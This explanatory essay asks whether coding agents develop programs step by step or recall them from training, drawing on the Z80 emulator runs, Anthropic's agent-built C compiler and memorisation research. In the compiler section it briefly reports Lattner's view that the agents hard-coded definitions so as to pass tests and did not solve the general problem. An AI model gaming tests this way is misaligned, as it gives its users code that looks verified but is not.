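# Do coding agents work out software step by step, or recall it from training?

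## How coding agents work and what is in dispute

A coding agent is a language model that can write code, run it, read the result and try again. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely developers on GitHub have adopted these tools, defines one as a model "running in a loop with tool access" that aims to complete a given goal. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A user describes a job in ordinary English, and the agent may take hundreds of small actions before it reports back.

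People have used coding agents to write whole programs, including emulators, which imitate another computer's hardware, and compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run. Programmers had published many emulators and compilers long before these models were trained, and the training data very probably included some of them. Observers therefore disagree about how agents produce such programs. Some watch an agent write, test and debug, and conclude that it developed the program much as a person would. Others see it produce a familiar kind of program in minutes and conclude that the model had already stored it. Judging between these views requires knowing what a model stores and what information it can access while it works.

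### Weights, tokens and context

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to estimate which piece of text is likely to come next. *How coding agents work*, by Simon Willison, gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". Given the first line of a Python function for downloading a file, a model will suggest the rest of the function. The pieces of text are called tokens, and each has a number. Willison's phrase contains six tokens.

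Training sets a model's weights. Developers start with random weights, run the model on a huge amount of text, including source code from public repositories, and after each batch adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. No step in this procedure stores documents for later lookup. If a model retains a program from its training data, it does so as a by-product of getting better at prediction, and the program is held in the same weights the model uses for everything else.

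Post-training, the later stages of training, teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that developers now post-train leading models together with the agent software that will run them. An agent's habit of running the tests before declaring a job finished may therefore come from the model's weights, as its code does.

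An ordinary coding agent's weights don't change after training, though there are experimental exceptions, such as the one in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). Apart from its weights, the model computes only from its context, which is the text it can read at that moment. The context has a maximum size, called the context window, which covers input and output tokens together (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The model keeps nothing between queries, so the software continues a conversation by sending the whole exchange again each time, with the newest message at the end.

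### One pass through the loop

A model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) shows how this works with Ark, a deliberately small agent whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python. On each pass, the harness gives the model a context made up of standing instructions, the user's task, any notes about the project, and a record of recent actions. The model replies with either a final answer or a request in a set format, such as to open a file or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the record and queries the model again.

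In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous one, so the record grows until it nears the limit of the context window and the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Ark sends only the four latest steps and a summary of which files the model has already read.

Suppose a project has a function, `parse_date`, that turns text into a date, and a test that applies it to a file of customer orders. The test fails, and the user asks the agent to fix it. The model first requests a test run. The harness runs the tests and returns an error: the month must be between 1 and 12. The model then requests the source file, which shows that the function splits the text at the slashes and takes the first number as the month. The context now contains the error but not the text that caused it, so the model requests an edit that adds a print statement above the failing line, then another test run. The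 output now includes `25/12/2026`, which shows that the orders put the day first. The model requests an edit that swaps the two numbers and removes the print statement, and the tests pass. Its next reply is a closing message with no request, which ends the loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists much the same sequence for the instruction "fix the failing tests".

The harness affects a coding agent's results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a comparison on 50 mobile-app programming tasks in which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The difference is between one task and six, so the exact ratio is not very reliable. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes how a harness update can change which tools the agent has, what enters its context and when it stops, even though the model stays the same. A coding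 agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and we cannot infer from it what the model's weights contain.

### Where the contents of a program come from

Everything in a finished program comes from one of four places. The obvious one is the model's weights, which in the date example supplied Python's syntax, the knowledge that some countries write the day first, and the technique of printing a value to see what it is.

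The user's instructions and documents are another source. Here they were a test and a one-line request, but they can include much more. When the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, had Claude Code write an emulator of the Z80, a 1970s processor, the agent had technical documentation and test programs on disk from the start.

Another source of information is execution feedback, which is whatever comes back from running code. The string `25/12/2026` came from it. The order file belonged to this one project, so a model that had never seen it could at best have guessed its format, though it might well have guessed right. Confusing day and month is such a common bug that a model could have swapped the numbers right after the first error, without printing anything. The corrected line would have been identical, so we can't tell from the finished code whether the model saw the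 format or guessed it.

The last source, selection among attempts, is easy to overlook. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so two runs of the same task can end differently. Valente ran each test task once and warns that the results may vary for this reason. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 5% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 64%. Someone who publishes only the attempt that worked has added information to the result, but at most log₂ *n* bits. For 1,024 attempts that is ten bits, hardly more than a single typed character. The rest of the winning program still had to come from the weights, the documents or the feedback.

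Feedback and selection both depend on the quality of the check. In one of Valente's tasks, Ark had to make a shop program reject orders that lacked a customer or products. Its patch passed every visible test, but when a hidden test supplied a customer record without an identifier, the program raised the wrong kind of error. Someone using the visible tests to choose among attempts would have kept that patch.

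### Learning while the weights stay fixed

After the print statement, the agent in the example handles the dates correctly, which it could not do before. It has learned something, at least in an everyday sense. Its weights have not changed, so what it learned must be in the context, or in files that the harness can read back into the context later. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) credits the concept to Brown and colleagues, who in 2020 described language models performing new tasks from a few examples or instructions in the prompt. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) contrasts it with in-weights learning, which changes the model's weights.

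*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much context can add to what a model already knows. It uses material that was largely absent from training, including the laws of a fictional country, newly invented programming languages, and real documents with the facts altered. Experts wrote 500 such contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a check without the contexts, the rate fell below 1%, so nearly all of the successes depended on text the model had only just read.

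The low totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from models from before early 2026 and the marking was strict. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page explains that a response counts only if it meets every one of its task's criteria, which average about 17. A model that succeeds by using the context still relies on its training, which gave it the ability to read an unfamiliar legal code and apply it. This is one reason why the question of whether a model learned something from the context or recalled it so often has a mixed answer.

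An agent can also lose what is in its context. According to Anthropic, each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context, so anything needed later must be saved to a file, such as the notes on preferences that the agent writes as it works. Even within a session, summarizing the context can drop details. To guard against this, antirez told the agent to keep a progress log and reread its instructions after each summary.

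### What "memorised" can mean

The claim that a model memorised a program can mean several things. In the narrowest sense, it means the model can reproduce text from its training data word for word. To test this, a researcher gives the model the opening of a training document and checks whether it continues with exactly the words that followed. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this definition. In one, a passage counts as memorised if the model reproduces it exactly when given the *k* tokens before it.

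*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that a passage that differs from the original by a semicolon is still memorised. A model can hold many such variants at once. The paper compares exact memorisation to lossless compression and near-exact memorisation to nearly lossless compression. For such passages, "decompressing" code from the weights is close to a literal description.

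A model might also retain the logic and organisation of a known program and express them in different code, which a comparison of texts would miss. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, but only in single functions of 10 to 50 lines. They took functions with distinctive logic from the later training data of four open models and showed each model only the function's opening and a little of the code before it. A coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on a set of inputs, usually ten, and counted them as equivalent if they behaved alike on at least 80%. To exclude solutions that a capable model would reach anyway, the researchers also required that an earlier version of the model, from before that stage of training, fail the same test.

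Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions passed while looking different from the original. In one case the model reproduced a function's city-specific values in completely reorganised code. For the largest model, comparing text missed 92% of the functions that behaved like their originals, and two thirds of the functions that looked like their originals behaved differently. A model can clearly show one kind of memorisation, of text or of behaviour, without the other. The percentages are weaker evidence because they cover what one late stage of training added, and some of the matches may reflect a general improvement in the model's programming. It is also hard to conclude much about the design of a whole emulator from a function of 50 lines.

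In the broadest sense, recall means remembering general techniques, such as how to parse a date, decode an instruction or lay out a test. Human programmers also rely heavily on this kind of recall, and people don't usually consider it a fault. A model can learn a technique without being able to recite any of the documents it learned from. *FictionalQA* (2025) observes the same of facts and styles. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) reserves "generalisation" for using patterns from training data to produce something new.

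The answer therefore depends on which sense one picks. If the agent in the date example had replaced the function's contents with Python's standard call for reading day-first dates, that line would have matched many public files word for word, but the agent would have chosen it because of the printed output. An emulator could show the reverse pattern if it contained no copied passages but closely followed the layout of existing emulators and used techniques that every emulator author knows.

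### The three views

The step-by-step view is that agents develop software as programmers do, by building it in increments, testing it and correcting it. antirez argued for this view after watching the Z80 emulator being built. The decompression view is that agents mainly output solutions already stored, perhaps inexactly, in their weights. antirez rejects this, partly because of where a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell short. The recombination view is that agents combine remembered techniques into new code and use feedback to correct it.

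These views overlap somewhat. antirez's post defending the step-by-step view also describes agents in the terms of the recombination view. A program stored inexactly would need debugging too, so seeing an agent fix bugs does not refute the decompression view. The views' predictions differ more clearly when the conditions change. Without the ability to run code, an agent that decompresses should still produce a famous program more or less intact, while one that depends on increments and tests should do much worse. If an agent can run tests but is asked for a program that nobody has written, the decompression view predicts failure. The recombination view predicts mixed results, with success as long as the parts are familiar and the tests can catch mistakes in joining them.

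## The view that agents develop software step by step

Much of the case for the step-by-step view comes from one experiment, which antirez ran in February 2026. Anthropic had just described how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. He found the setup strange because the agent had no documentation for the processor its compiler targeted and almost no human guidance, and programmers seldom use coding agents that way. So he gave the same model the reference material a human programmer would want, on a job that would take an hour or two at most.

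The task was to write an emulator for the Z80, the processor in the ZX Spectrum home computer. The emulator had to read a Z80 program one instruction at a time and change its own copy of the processor's registers and memory exactly as the chip would. Much of the difficulty lies in the flags, single bits that record facts about the latest result, such as whether it was zero.

### The Z80 run

antirez wrote a design file with a high-level description of the emulator and a list of working rules. He then had one Claude Code session search the internet for Z80 documentation and save the useful facts as text files. That session might have come across source code from other emulators, so he deleted it. He also supplied test programs, the Spectrum's built-in software and a few other programs that could show whether the emulator worked.

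A new session then wrote the emulator from these files. The rules barred it from using the internet or looking for similar source code on the disk, and antirez watched to make sure it stayed offline. He sent it no messages while it worked. After 20 to 30 minutes it had written about 1,200 lines of C, not counting comments and blank lines, and the emulator passed two demanding test programs, ZEXDOC and ZEXALL.

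antirez explains in *ZOT*, the project's public repository, how the two programs work. They divide the Z80's instructions into 67 groups and run each group on a large number of input combinations. They reduce all the resulting registers and flags to a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if any result does, and compare it with the checksum from a real Z80. ZEXDOC covers only the six documented flags. ZEXALL adds two undocumented ones, which are harder to get right because the rule for setting them varies from one kind of instruction to another.

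An emulator that passes ZEXALL therefore computes the right results for practically every instruction, though the checksums don't cover timing. When a group fails, the checksum doesn't show which instruction or input caused it, so the agent had to work that out itself. It also had to get the test programs to run, since they were written for CP/M, an operating system from the 1970s. The agent inspected their machine code, found that they used only three of CP/M's functions, and wrote those three.

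*ZOT* also mentions that human feedback steered some design decisions "constantly", while the blog post describes "zero steering" for the Z80. The repository covers the whole project, including later parts where antirez intervened, so both accounts may be right.

### The Spectrum and its tapes

To emulate the rest of the ZX Spectrum, antirez repeated the procedure with much more detailed design notes and some games for testing. In a new session, the agent finished in about ten minutes. As it worked, it wrote its own monitoring code to track what the Z80 did at each step and how this changed the machine's state. He then asked for a simple program to display the emulator on a desktop computer, and the game Jetpac ran immediately, with sound.

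Loading games from tape went less well. The Spectrum's loading routine repeatedly checks the tape signal and measures the time between changes. Two pulses of 855 clock cycles each stand for a 0, and two of 1,710 stand for a 1. The emulator has to update the signal between individual instructions, or the routine will misread it. The agent's main function, `zx_frame()`, ran a whole screen frame of 69,888 cycles before returning. The agent had handled the tape signal with callbacks and other abstractions that antirez considered wrong. He asked it to let other code call a smaller function, `zx_tick()`, directly to run one instruction at a time. A few minutes later the emulator could load a tape.

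A human expert diagnosed the problem and supplied the new structure, so the tape loader is weaker evidence than the Z80 emulator of what the agent can do alone. But the failure fits the step-by-step view fairly well. As antirez points out, the agent couldn't easily run the graphical emulator and watch the screen border change as data arrived, so it did worst where it had the least feedback. Public Spectrum emulators commonly load tapes, so an agent copying one from its weights should have got this part right too.

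### The argument from increments and bugs

antirez reports that the agent added the Z80's instructions one class at a time and tested continually. Bugs appeared, and it fixed them with integration tests, memory dumps and print statements. In his view it worked "in a very similar way to how a human programmer would do it" and did not "uncompress" a complete emulator from its weights. He supports this with two other points, one about the assembler that Anthropic's compiler project lacked and one about a search for copied code that he had agents carry out afterwards.

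On this view, the agent's weights did not hold a finished emulator, because the agent built one in stages and its early versions had bugs. If the weights had held one, the agent would not have needed to build it in stages, and its first version would have worked.

The stages are the weaker half of this evidence, because the design file required the agent to commit each solid piece of progress, extend the tests as it added features and test before every commit. An agent that could have written the whole emulator in one go would still have worked in stages under those rules.

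The bugs are better evidence, because no rule required them. They show that the agent did not start from a complete and correct copy, although it could have started from an inexact one. The strongest support for the step-by-step view is how agents find bugs, since the location of a bug in a new program can't be in the training data.

A developer's account on pavkam.dev (2026) gives two good examples of agents working step by step. The developer had agents build an emulator of the ES-1841, a Soviet copy of the IBM PC XT. In one case, MS-DOS loaded one of its system files and then began executing uninitialized memory. The agent wrote a script to extract the file from the disk image, disassembled the file, and compared the result with a record of what the emulated processor had executed. In about 20 minutes it found a badly implemented processor instruction. In the other case, a game failed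 to draw its ladders properly. The developer suspected the graphics code, but the agent traced the fault to an instruction that fills a block of memory.

In both cases the agent reached a correct conclusion about this program from evidence it had just gathered, and in the second case that conclusion contradicted its user's guess. A memorized emulator would not have helped it do that. The agent may well have learned the debugging methods in training, as the recombination view also implies. The ES-1841 emulator as a whole is weaker evidence of independent work, because the developer's source material included an existing driver for Soviet PC clones from MAME, a large public emulator.

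### The missing control

antirez himself suggested the obvious control, which is to have an agent write the same emulators without any documentation and compare the results. He didn't find the time, and nobody appears to have published such a run since.

The outcome would be hard to interpret. If the agent did just as well, its weights would evidently hold enough information about the Z80, but it could have learned that from manuals and articles as easily as from source code. It could also still use ZEXALL to correct its mistakes. The step-by-step and decompression views differ more sharply on what an agent can do without running code, so a more informative experiment would also take away the tests, ask for the whole emulator in one reply, and then count how many of ZEXALL's 67 groups the emulator passed.

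Some indirect evidence suggests that documentation matters. A post on pavkam.dev reports that agents were excellent at applying a specification and "much worse at reconstructing an undocumented Soviet peripheral from vibes". Both tasks were part of one project, but such a peripheral is also likely to be rare in the training data, so we can't tell whether the agents struggled for lack of documentation or lack of training examples. Hackaday (2026) describes a hobbyist who had Claude write a Wordle game in Z80 assembly language, apparently without giving it a datasheet. Claude used some instructions that don't exist, and stopped once the hobbyist corrected it. The task was to program the Z80 rather than emulate it, and according to a reader's comment the model was Sonnet 4.5, which is older and weaker than the one antirez used. Still, a model that perfectly remembered even one Z80 emulator would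 have had a complete list of the valid instructions.

Changing the processor would be a cleaner test than removing the documents. Someone could shuffle the Z80's instruction codes, write a matching specification and ask an agent for an emulator. An agent that relied on memorized emulators would tend to use the real codes by mistake. No one seems to have published this test either, at least for a full emulator, but some Hackaday readers report trying something similar. One had an AI write the game of Nim for a homemade 6-bit processor. Another invented an assembly language for a few simple processors and says the model could write programs in it and find bugs. If these reports are accurate, models can work with processors that are absent from their training data. However, the readers give few details, and writing a short program for a processor is a much smaller job than emulating it.

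### Later emulators

Other programmers soon had similar results. Within a month, A.C. Jokela had Claude write a Z80 emulator from the manufacturer's manual and a detailed plan of the program's architecture. According to Jokela's *Enframing the Code*, the emulator was 1,300 lines of C, passed 117 unit tests and could run CP/M programs. Claude also wrote the unit tests, so they are a weaker check than ZEXALL.

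One of the 117 tests failed at first because the emulator counted the time for certain two-part instructions twice. Jokela initially took this as a sign of original work, reasoning that copied code would have had the timing right. In *Enframing the Code*, from March 2026, Jokela instead calls the question of where the same emulator's code came from unanswerable, because the model's training data included dozens of Z80 emulators and nobody can separate what it learned from each. Jokela also no longer treats the rule against consulting other emulators as a guarantee of original work, since the rule could not remove anything from the model's weights.

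In *CPeMulator*, deg describes a third Z80 emulator, written in Rust with Claude in a day. It boots the original CP/M 2.2 and runs software such as WordStar and Turbo Pascal. It passes ZEXDOC but fails one instruction group in ZEXALL, because it doesn't model an internal Z80 register that affects the undocumented flags. Some mature public emulators do model that register, so the gap is slight evidence that Claude didn't copy one of them wholesale. deg credits the quick result to exhaustive documentation and to tests that objectively check whether the processor is correct.

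These repetitions make it unlikely that antirez was just lucky. But they do little to show where the code came from, because each used good documentation, ready-made software to test against, and a Claude model whose training data very probably included Z80 emulators.

A broader test gave much lower results. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used EmulatorBench, a benchmark in which agents build emulators for 16 game systems in Rust. Each agent gets a specification and diagnostic tests, and works in a sandbox without any existing emulator to consult. Three mid-2026 models, each in two harnesses, had average scores between 0 and 0.275, where 1 is presumably a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol did best. In the paper's own harness, however, agents reproduced the Sega Genesis and the Game Boy Color.

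Public emulators exist for many game systems, so if models could recall them from training, these scores should have been higher. But the scores also weaken the inference from the Z80 that documents and tests are enough. The Z80 may have been unusually easy, because it has a small, regular instruction set and two test programs that cover almost all of it. I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers, which Karten and colleagues call preliminary. GLM-5.2 scored 0 in one harness and 0.208 in the other, and the team was surprised that Opus 5 did so badly.

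### How closely agents test like programmers

The step-by-step view also holds that agents work as human programmers do. *Using an AI coding agent with oracle-based testing* provides a human example for comparison. Its author wrote the core of an emulator for the CP-1610, an obscure processor, by hand, and built tests to compare every instruction's effects with those of an older, trusted emulator. The tests covered registers, flags, memory and cycle counts, and took a lot of effort to build. The author considers them the most important design decision in the project.

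Agents had a similar opportunity in GBA Eval, a benchmark that Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) present in *Introducing GBA Eval*. The agent must write an emulator of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld Nintendo console, from scratch. The console has no source of randomness, so the same game and button presses always produce the same pictures. The benchmark feeds each emulator button presses recorded from real play and compares every frame with the output of Mesen2, a highly accurate public emulator. It also tests sound and hardware behaviour, but Epoch AI notes that the gameplay comparison carries the most weight.

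Agents have 24 hours and can observe how the reference emulator responds to any game and any input, but they make little use of it. As Niederman, Yang and Erdil explain in *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, most models wrote tests that only let a game start up, without pressing a button. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 sometimes got past the start menu, but no model played the games. Their emulators usually start games well but go wrong once play begins.

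These agents do write code, test it and correct it, so the step-by-step description fits what they do. But they are worse than a good programmer at deciding what to test. According to Erdil, this is because the remaining bugs in an emulator get rarer and rarer, and some show up only once in millions of frames. Human developers find them by playing the games themselves and later by collecting bug reports from other players. For the Z80, most of that work was unnecessary because someone else had chosen the test cases in the ZEXALL test program years before. The developer at pavkam.dev had no such program for the whole ES-1841. Letting an agent loop unattended overnight worked poorly, and the developer ended up relying on thousands of tests, including one that started the machine's original built-in software and followed it through all fourteen stages of its self-test.

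## The view that agents decompress code stored in their weights

On the decompression view, agents can write Z80 emulators so quickly because their weights already contain earlier ones. The liveliest argument over this view began in February 2026, after Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler in Rust.

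### The compiler project

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He ran 16 agents at once, each with its own copy of a shared code repository and no internet access. No agent directed the others. An agent reserved a task, such as parsing `if` statements, by writing a small file. When it finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes. A script then started a new session, which had to work out the state of the project from notes left by earlier sessions.

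Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also compile the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it had a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites. On Hacker News, however, a developer who goes by MaskRay reported that the RISC-V build of Linux 6.9 succeeded but the x86 build ran into many errors.

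Carlini specified parts of the design, such as the kind of internal representation, but not how to build them. He put most of his effort into tests. When the agents started on the kernel, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes, so he used GCC, an established open-source compiler, as a reference. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, picked at random, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and swapping files between the two compilers narrowed it down. This let the agents check their compiler against GCC's behaviour but did not show them its source code.

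### Compilers in the training data

Critics answer that Opus 4.6 had already seen that source code. According to *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, the model's training data almost certainly included GCC, the rival compiler Clang and many smaller C compilers, so Carlini was wrong to call the project a clean-room implementation. One critic quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* objected that the agents had trained "on the same code they were asked to reproduce". On Hacker News, a commenter called gmueckl described the project as a "brute force attempt to decompress fuzzily stored knowledge", with a big test suite steering the output towards what Carlini wanted.

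Another commenter replied that Claude can't have decompressed this compiler word for word, because no such compiler in Rust existed on the internet. That is nearly right. A small C compiler written in Rust, *wrecc*, was public by 2024, but it targets only one kind of processor and relies on other programs for the last steps of compilation. The reply therefore rules out replaying a single stored text but not translating one, which was gmueckl's answer. Models that translate between human languages form internal concepts that belong to no particular language, and gmueckl argued that the word "Rust" in a prompt may likewise bring out a stored compiler in a different syntax.

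The most expert support for this idea comes from Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, the set of compiler components underneath Clang. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner went through the compiler's history and found that the first major commit laid down the basic architecture all at once. The design resembles LLVM's and shares some of its names, including GetElementPtr, an instruction that computes the address of an item inside a larger data structure, and Mem2Reg, a step that moves variables out of memory. Lattner concludes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and sees nothing novel in the result.

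The first commit is good evidence that the architecture came from the weights. The agents can't have learned much about it from tests, because there was hardly a compiler to test, and Carlini had asked for only a few of its features. But the architecture is standard textbook material, as Lattner points out, so a model could know it without having stored any particular compiler's code.

The claim about translation goes further, and the evidence for it is mixed. A Hacker News commenter who knows both GCC and LLVM saw some borrowed LLVM names in the new compiler but little other similarity. Derek Jones, who has written commercial compilers, at first assumed that Claude had regurgitated pieces of existing ones. But searches for a selection of the comments in the code found no matches, he writes in Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026). The code also had long chains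 of functions ending in one that just assigns a value, which is unlike the style of most human compiler writers. A translator could reword every comment and still keep the structure, so the search is evidence only against copied text.

Size is a better argument against wholesale translation. GCC and LLVM each have millions of lines of code. To reduce either to 100,000 lines of Rust, Claude would have had to leave out more than nine tenths of it and make the rest fit together, which is itself design work. This argument doesn't rule out recall of individual files. Lattner mentions that some observers found standard headers and utility code that strongly resemble existing versions. Some resemblance was unavoidable in the headers, because they declare functions whose names other software depends on, but they are also a likely place for near-verbatim recall.

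### Flaws that GCC and Clang do not share

Lattner considers the compiler's mistakes its most revealing feature. Its optimizer re-reads assembly text when it should work on the internal representation, and its parser handles errors in the source poorly. The compiler also appears to hard-code the definitions its tests need instead of parsing the operating system's header files. To Lattner, these choices suggest that the agents were trying to pass the tests more than to solve the general problem.

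If that is right, it counts against the decompression view, because GCC and Clang both parse system headers and a faithful copy of either would too. The shortcut looks much more like a reaction to the tests. But Lattner may have overstated this flaw, because the project's public repository, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, lists system headers among the things a user must have installed.

In a clearer example, Jones found that the compiler accepts many programs that break the rules of C, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole data structure or declare the same name twice in one place. Jones attributes this to the training data, which consists of source code that compiles and so contains no such errors. That could explain the gap if the model learned C mostly from C programs, but a model that was replaying GCC should have reproduced the code in GCC that detects these errors. A simpler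 explanation is that the tests may have consisted mainly of valid programs, in which case the agents would have had little sign that the checks were missing.

### How many bits are missing

Information theory gives "decompress" an exact meaning. Suppose two people have identical copies of a language model, and one wants to send the other a text. If the model gives the text a probability *p*, the sender needs about −log₂ *p* further bits to specify it, so a more probable text needs fewer bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one object among a million. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes arithmetic coding, which comes within about two bits of the −log₂ *p* limit.

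The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the missing bits add up token by token. A program of 10,000 tokens would be roughly the size of antirez's Z80 emulator. The table shows how many bits are missing at three average probabilities per correct token, and how often a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities would produce the exact program.

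| Average probability of each correct token | Bits still needed | Chance that one attempt is exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 1,520 | practically zero |
| 0.999 | about 14 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.9999 | about 1.4 | about 37% |

At 0.9999, the model has more or less memorised the program, since more than a third of its attempts would be perfect. At 0.999, an attempt would usually go wrong somewhere, but 14 bits would be enough to correct it, less than two typed characters hold. Someone who could recognise the right program could find it by sampling tens of thousands of attempts. At 0.9, no feasible number of attempts would produce the right program. The missing 1,520 bits amount to a long series of decisions about the program, and they would have to come from documents, execution feedback or somewhere else outside the weights.

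These figures are averages, so they don't show how the uncertainty is spread across tokens. If every correct token had a probability of exactly 0.9, a model that always took its most probable token would print the whole program without help. In real code, most tokens are nearly certain and the uncertainty is concentrated at a few points. A correct token that is not the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, so it accounts for at least one missing bit. A program with 1.4 bits missing can therefore contain at most one such token, and a program with 14 bits missing can contain at most 14. With 1,520 bits missing there could be hundreds, and a wrong choice at any of them can change the rest of the program.

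*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example from a 50-token passage of training data. One correct token ranked second, so the model missed it when it always chose the top token, and then drifted further from the original. When the same model sampled tokens instead, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the passage exactly, or about 96% per token. At that rate, the model would still lack more than 500 bits of the information needed to reproduce a 10,000-token program. A model can therefore be likely to reproduce many short passages of a program without being able to reproduce the whole.

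A defender of the decompression view could answer that even 1,520 bits is very little. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) count about 17 bits per token for text sent without a model's help. On that scale, a model with an average of 0.9 has supplied 99% of the program. But much of that 99% is spelling, syntax and convention, which the model would also supply for a program nobody had written before. The bit count also leaves out the size of the model, while a full description of data includes both the model and the bits that remain (*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, 2025). Hacker News commenters argued over whether a terabyte of weights could hold a significant part of the internet, but a compiler's source is tiny by comparison, so total capacity can't settle whether Claude stored a compiler's source.

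The probability that Opus 4.6 assigns to the source code of GCC or LLVM would help test this view, but Carlini's post reports no probabilities. Probabilities for the new compiler's own code would be hard to interpret, because a model tends to assign high probability to its own output whether or not it stored anything similar. *Llamazip* (2025) suggests that measuring probabilities can detect memory of specific documents, at least in smaller models. Its compressor, based on Meta's Llama model, shrank documents from the model's training data more than documents the model had not seen.

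### Could the tests have supplied the rest?

The C compiler is about a hundred times as long as the program in the table. At ten tokens a line, it has about a million tokens. Even if the model gave each correct token a probability of 0.9999, about 144 bits would be missing, making a perfect first attempt practically impossible. Shape of Code makes a similar calculation for the compiler's 351 files. If each file independently had a 99% chance of being right, there would be a 2.9% chance that all of them were. To be plausible, the decompression view therefore has to include tests to correct the output, as gmueckl's version does.

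The amount of work is harder to explain on this view. The agents wrote about 140 tokens for every token in the finished compiler. Many of those tokens were commands, notes and documentation, but the ratio is still much higher than expected if the agents were reproducing a stored program and correcting a few errors.

Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, attempt a problem, ask ten yes-or-no questions about its solution and then revise it. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 answered the questions, so Haiku received exactly ten bits of outside information. On 44 short Python problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, Haiku now got 37.9% right. When Haiku answered its own questions instead, it still got 36.4% right. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from going over the problem again, and the result is little evidence that a few outside bits brought out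 stored knowledge. A failed test might also help an agent by prompting it to reconsider, even when the result contains little information about the bug.

### What inexact storage would mean

The critics' word "fuzzily" suggests lossy compression, which saves space by accepting errors. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats the training of language models as lossy compression and explains its two quantities, the rate (how much information the compressor keeps) and the distortion (the resulting error). Distortion is easy to define for a photograph, because one can compare the restored picture with the original, but for a program someone has to decide which differences count.

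How closely one compiler copies another depends on how distortion is measured. If it means differences in the text, a Rust version of Clang is almost entirely distorted. If it means differences in behaviour, two compilers can be nearly identical without sharing a line of code. If only the general design counts, most C compilers are copies of one another, including those written by students who have never read another compiler's code.

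The decompression view therefore predicts less the more distortion it allows. A strict version predicts that an agent's program will share oddities with some original, such as unusual names, bugs or strange design decisions. The LLVM names in Claude's compiler are weak evidence of this kind, because articles and course notes also use them. A loose version predicts only that the program will be conventional, which the recombination view also predicts.

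One flaw that Jones found fits the idea of inexact storage fairly well. The compiler contains code for common subexpression elimination, a standard optimization in which a program computes a repeated expression only once. But when Jones compiled a few test programs and looked at the machine code, the optimization had not happened. One might expect an inexact copy to include code that has the right name and general structure but does nothing. However, a programmer who never checked the output could easily make the same mistake.

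*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) proposes a stricter test, which counts a text as memorised if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model output it exactly. Nobody can apply this test to Claude's compiler, because there is no original to compare it with. One could apply it to GCC's source files, but a positive result would show only that Opus 4.6 can reproduce them, not that it did so while writing a compiler in another language.

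### Earlier models and the assembler

Some defenders of the project argued that if training on the internet were enough, older models should also have been able to write the compiler. According to Carlini, earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. gmueckl answered that newer models may simply store their training data more accurately. The comparison shows that having compilers in the training data is not enough, but it does not distinguish better storage from better programming, since either would make newer models more successful.

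antirez based his objection on the assembler, the program that turns a compiler's textual output into machine code. He considers writing one "quite a mechanical process". It is also, in his view, the part of the project most closely tied to memorised material. If models unpacked stored programs, the assembler should have been among the easiest parts. Yet when Carlini published his account, the assembler and the linker, which joins pieces of machine code into a finished program, were still somewhat buggy, and he used GCC's tools for the demonstration video.

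This may have other causes. The agents started on the assembler and linker last, so these had the least time to improve. An assembler is also more complex than it sounds. One Hacker News commenter explained that x86 instructions vary in length, so the assembler can't know the address an instruction should refer to until it has worked out the lengths of the instructions in between, and some of those lengths depend on addresses too. Another commenter wondered whether the agents lacked a test suite for this part.

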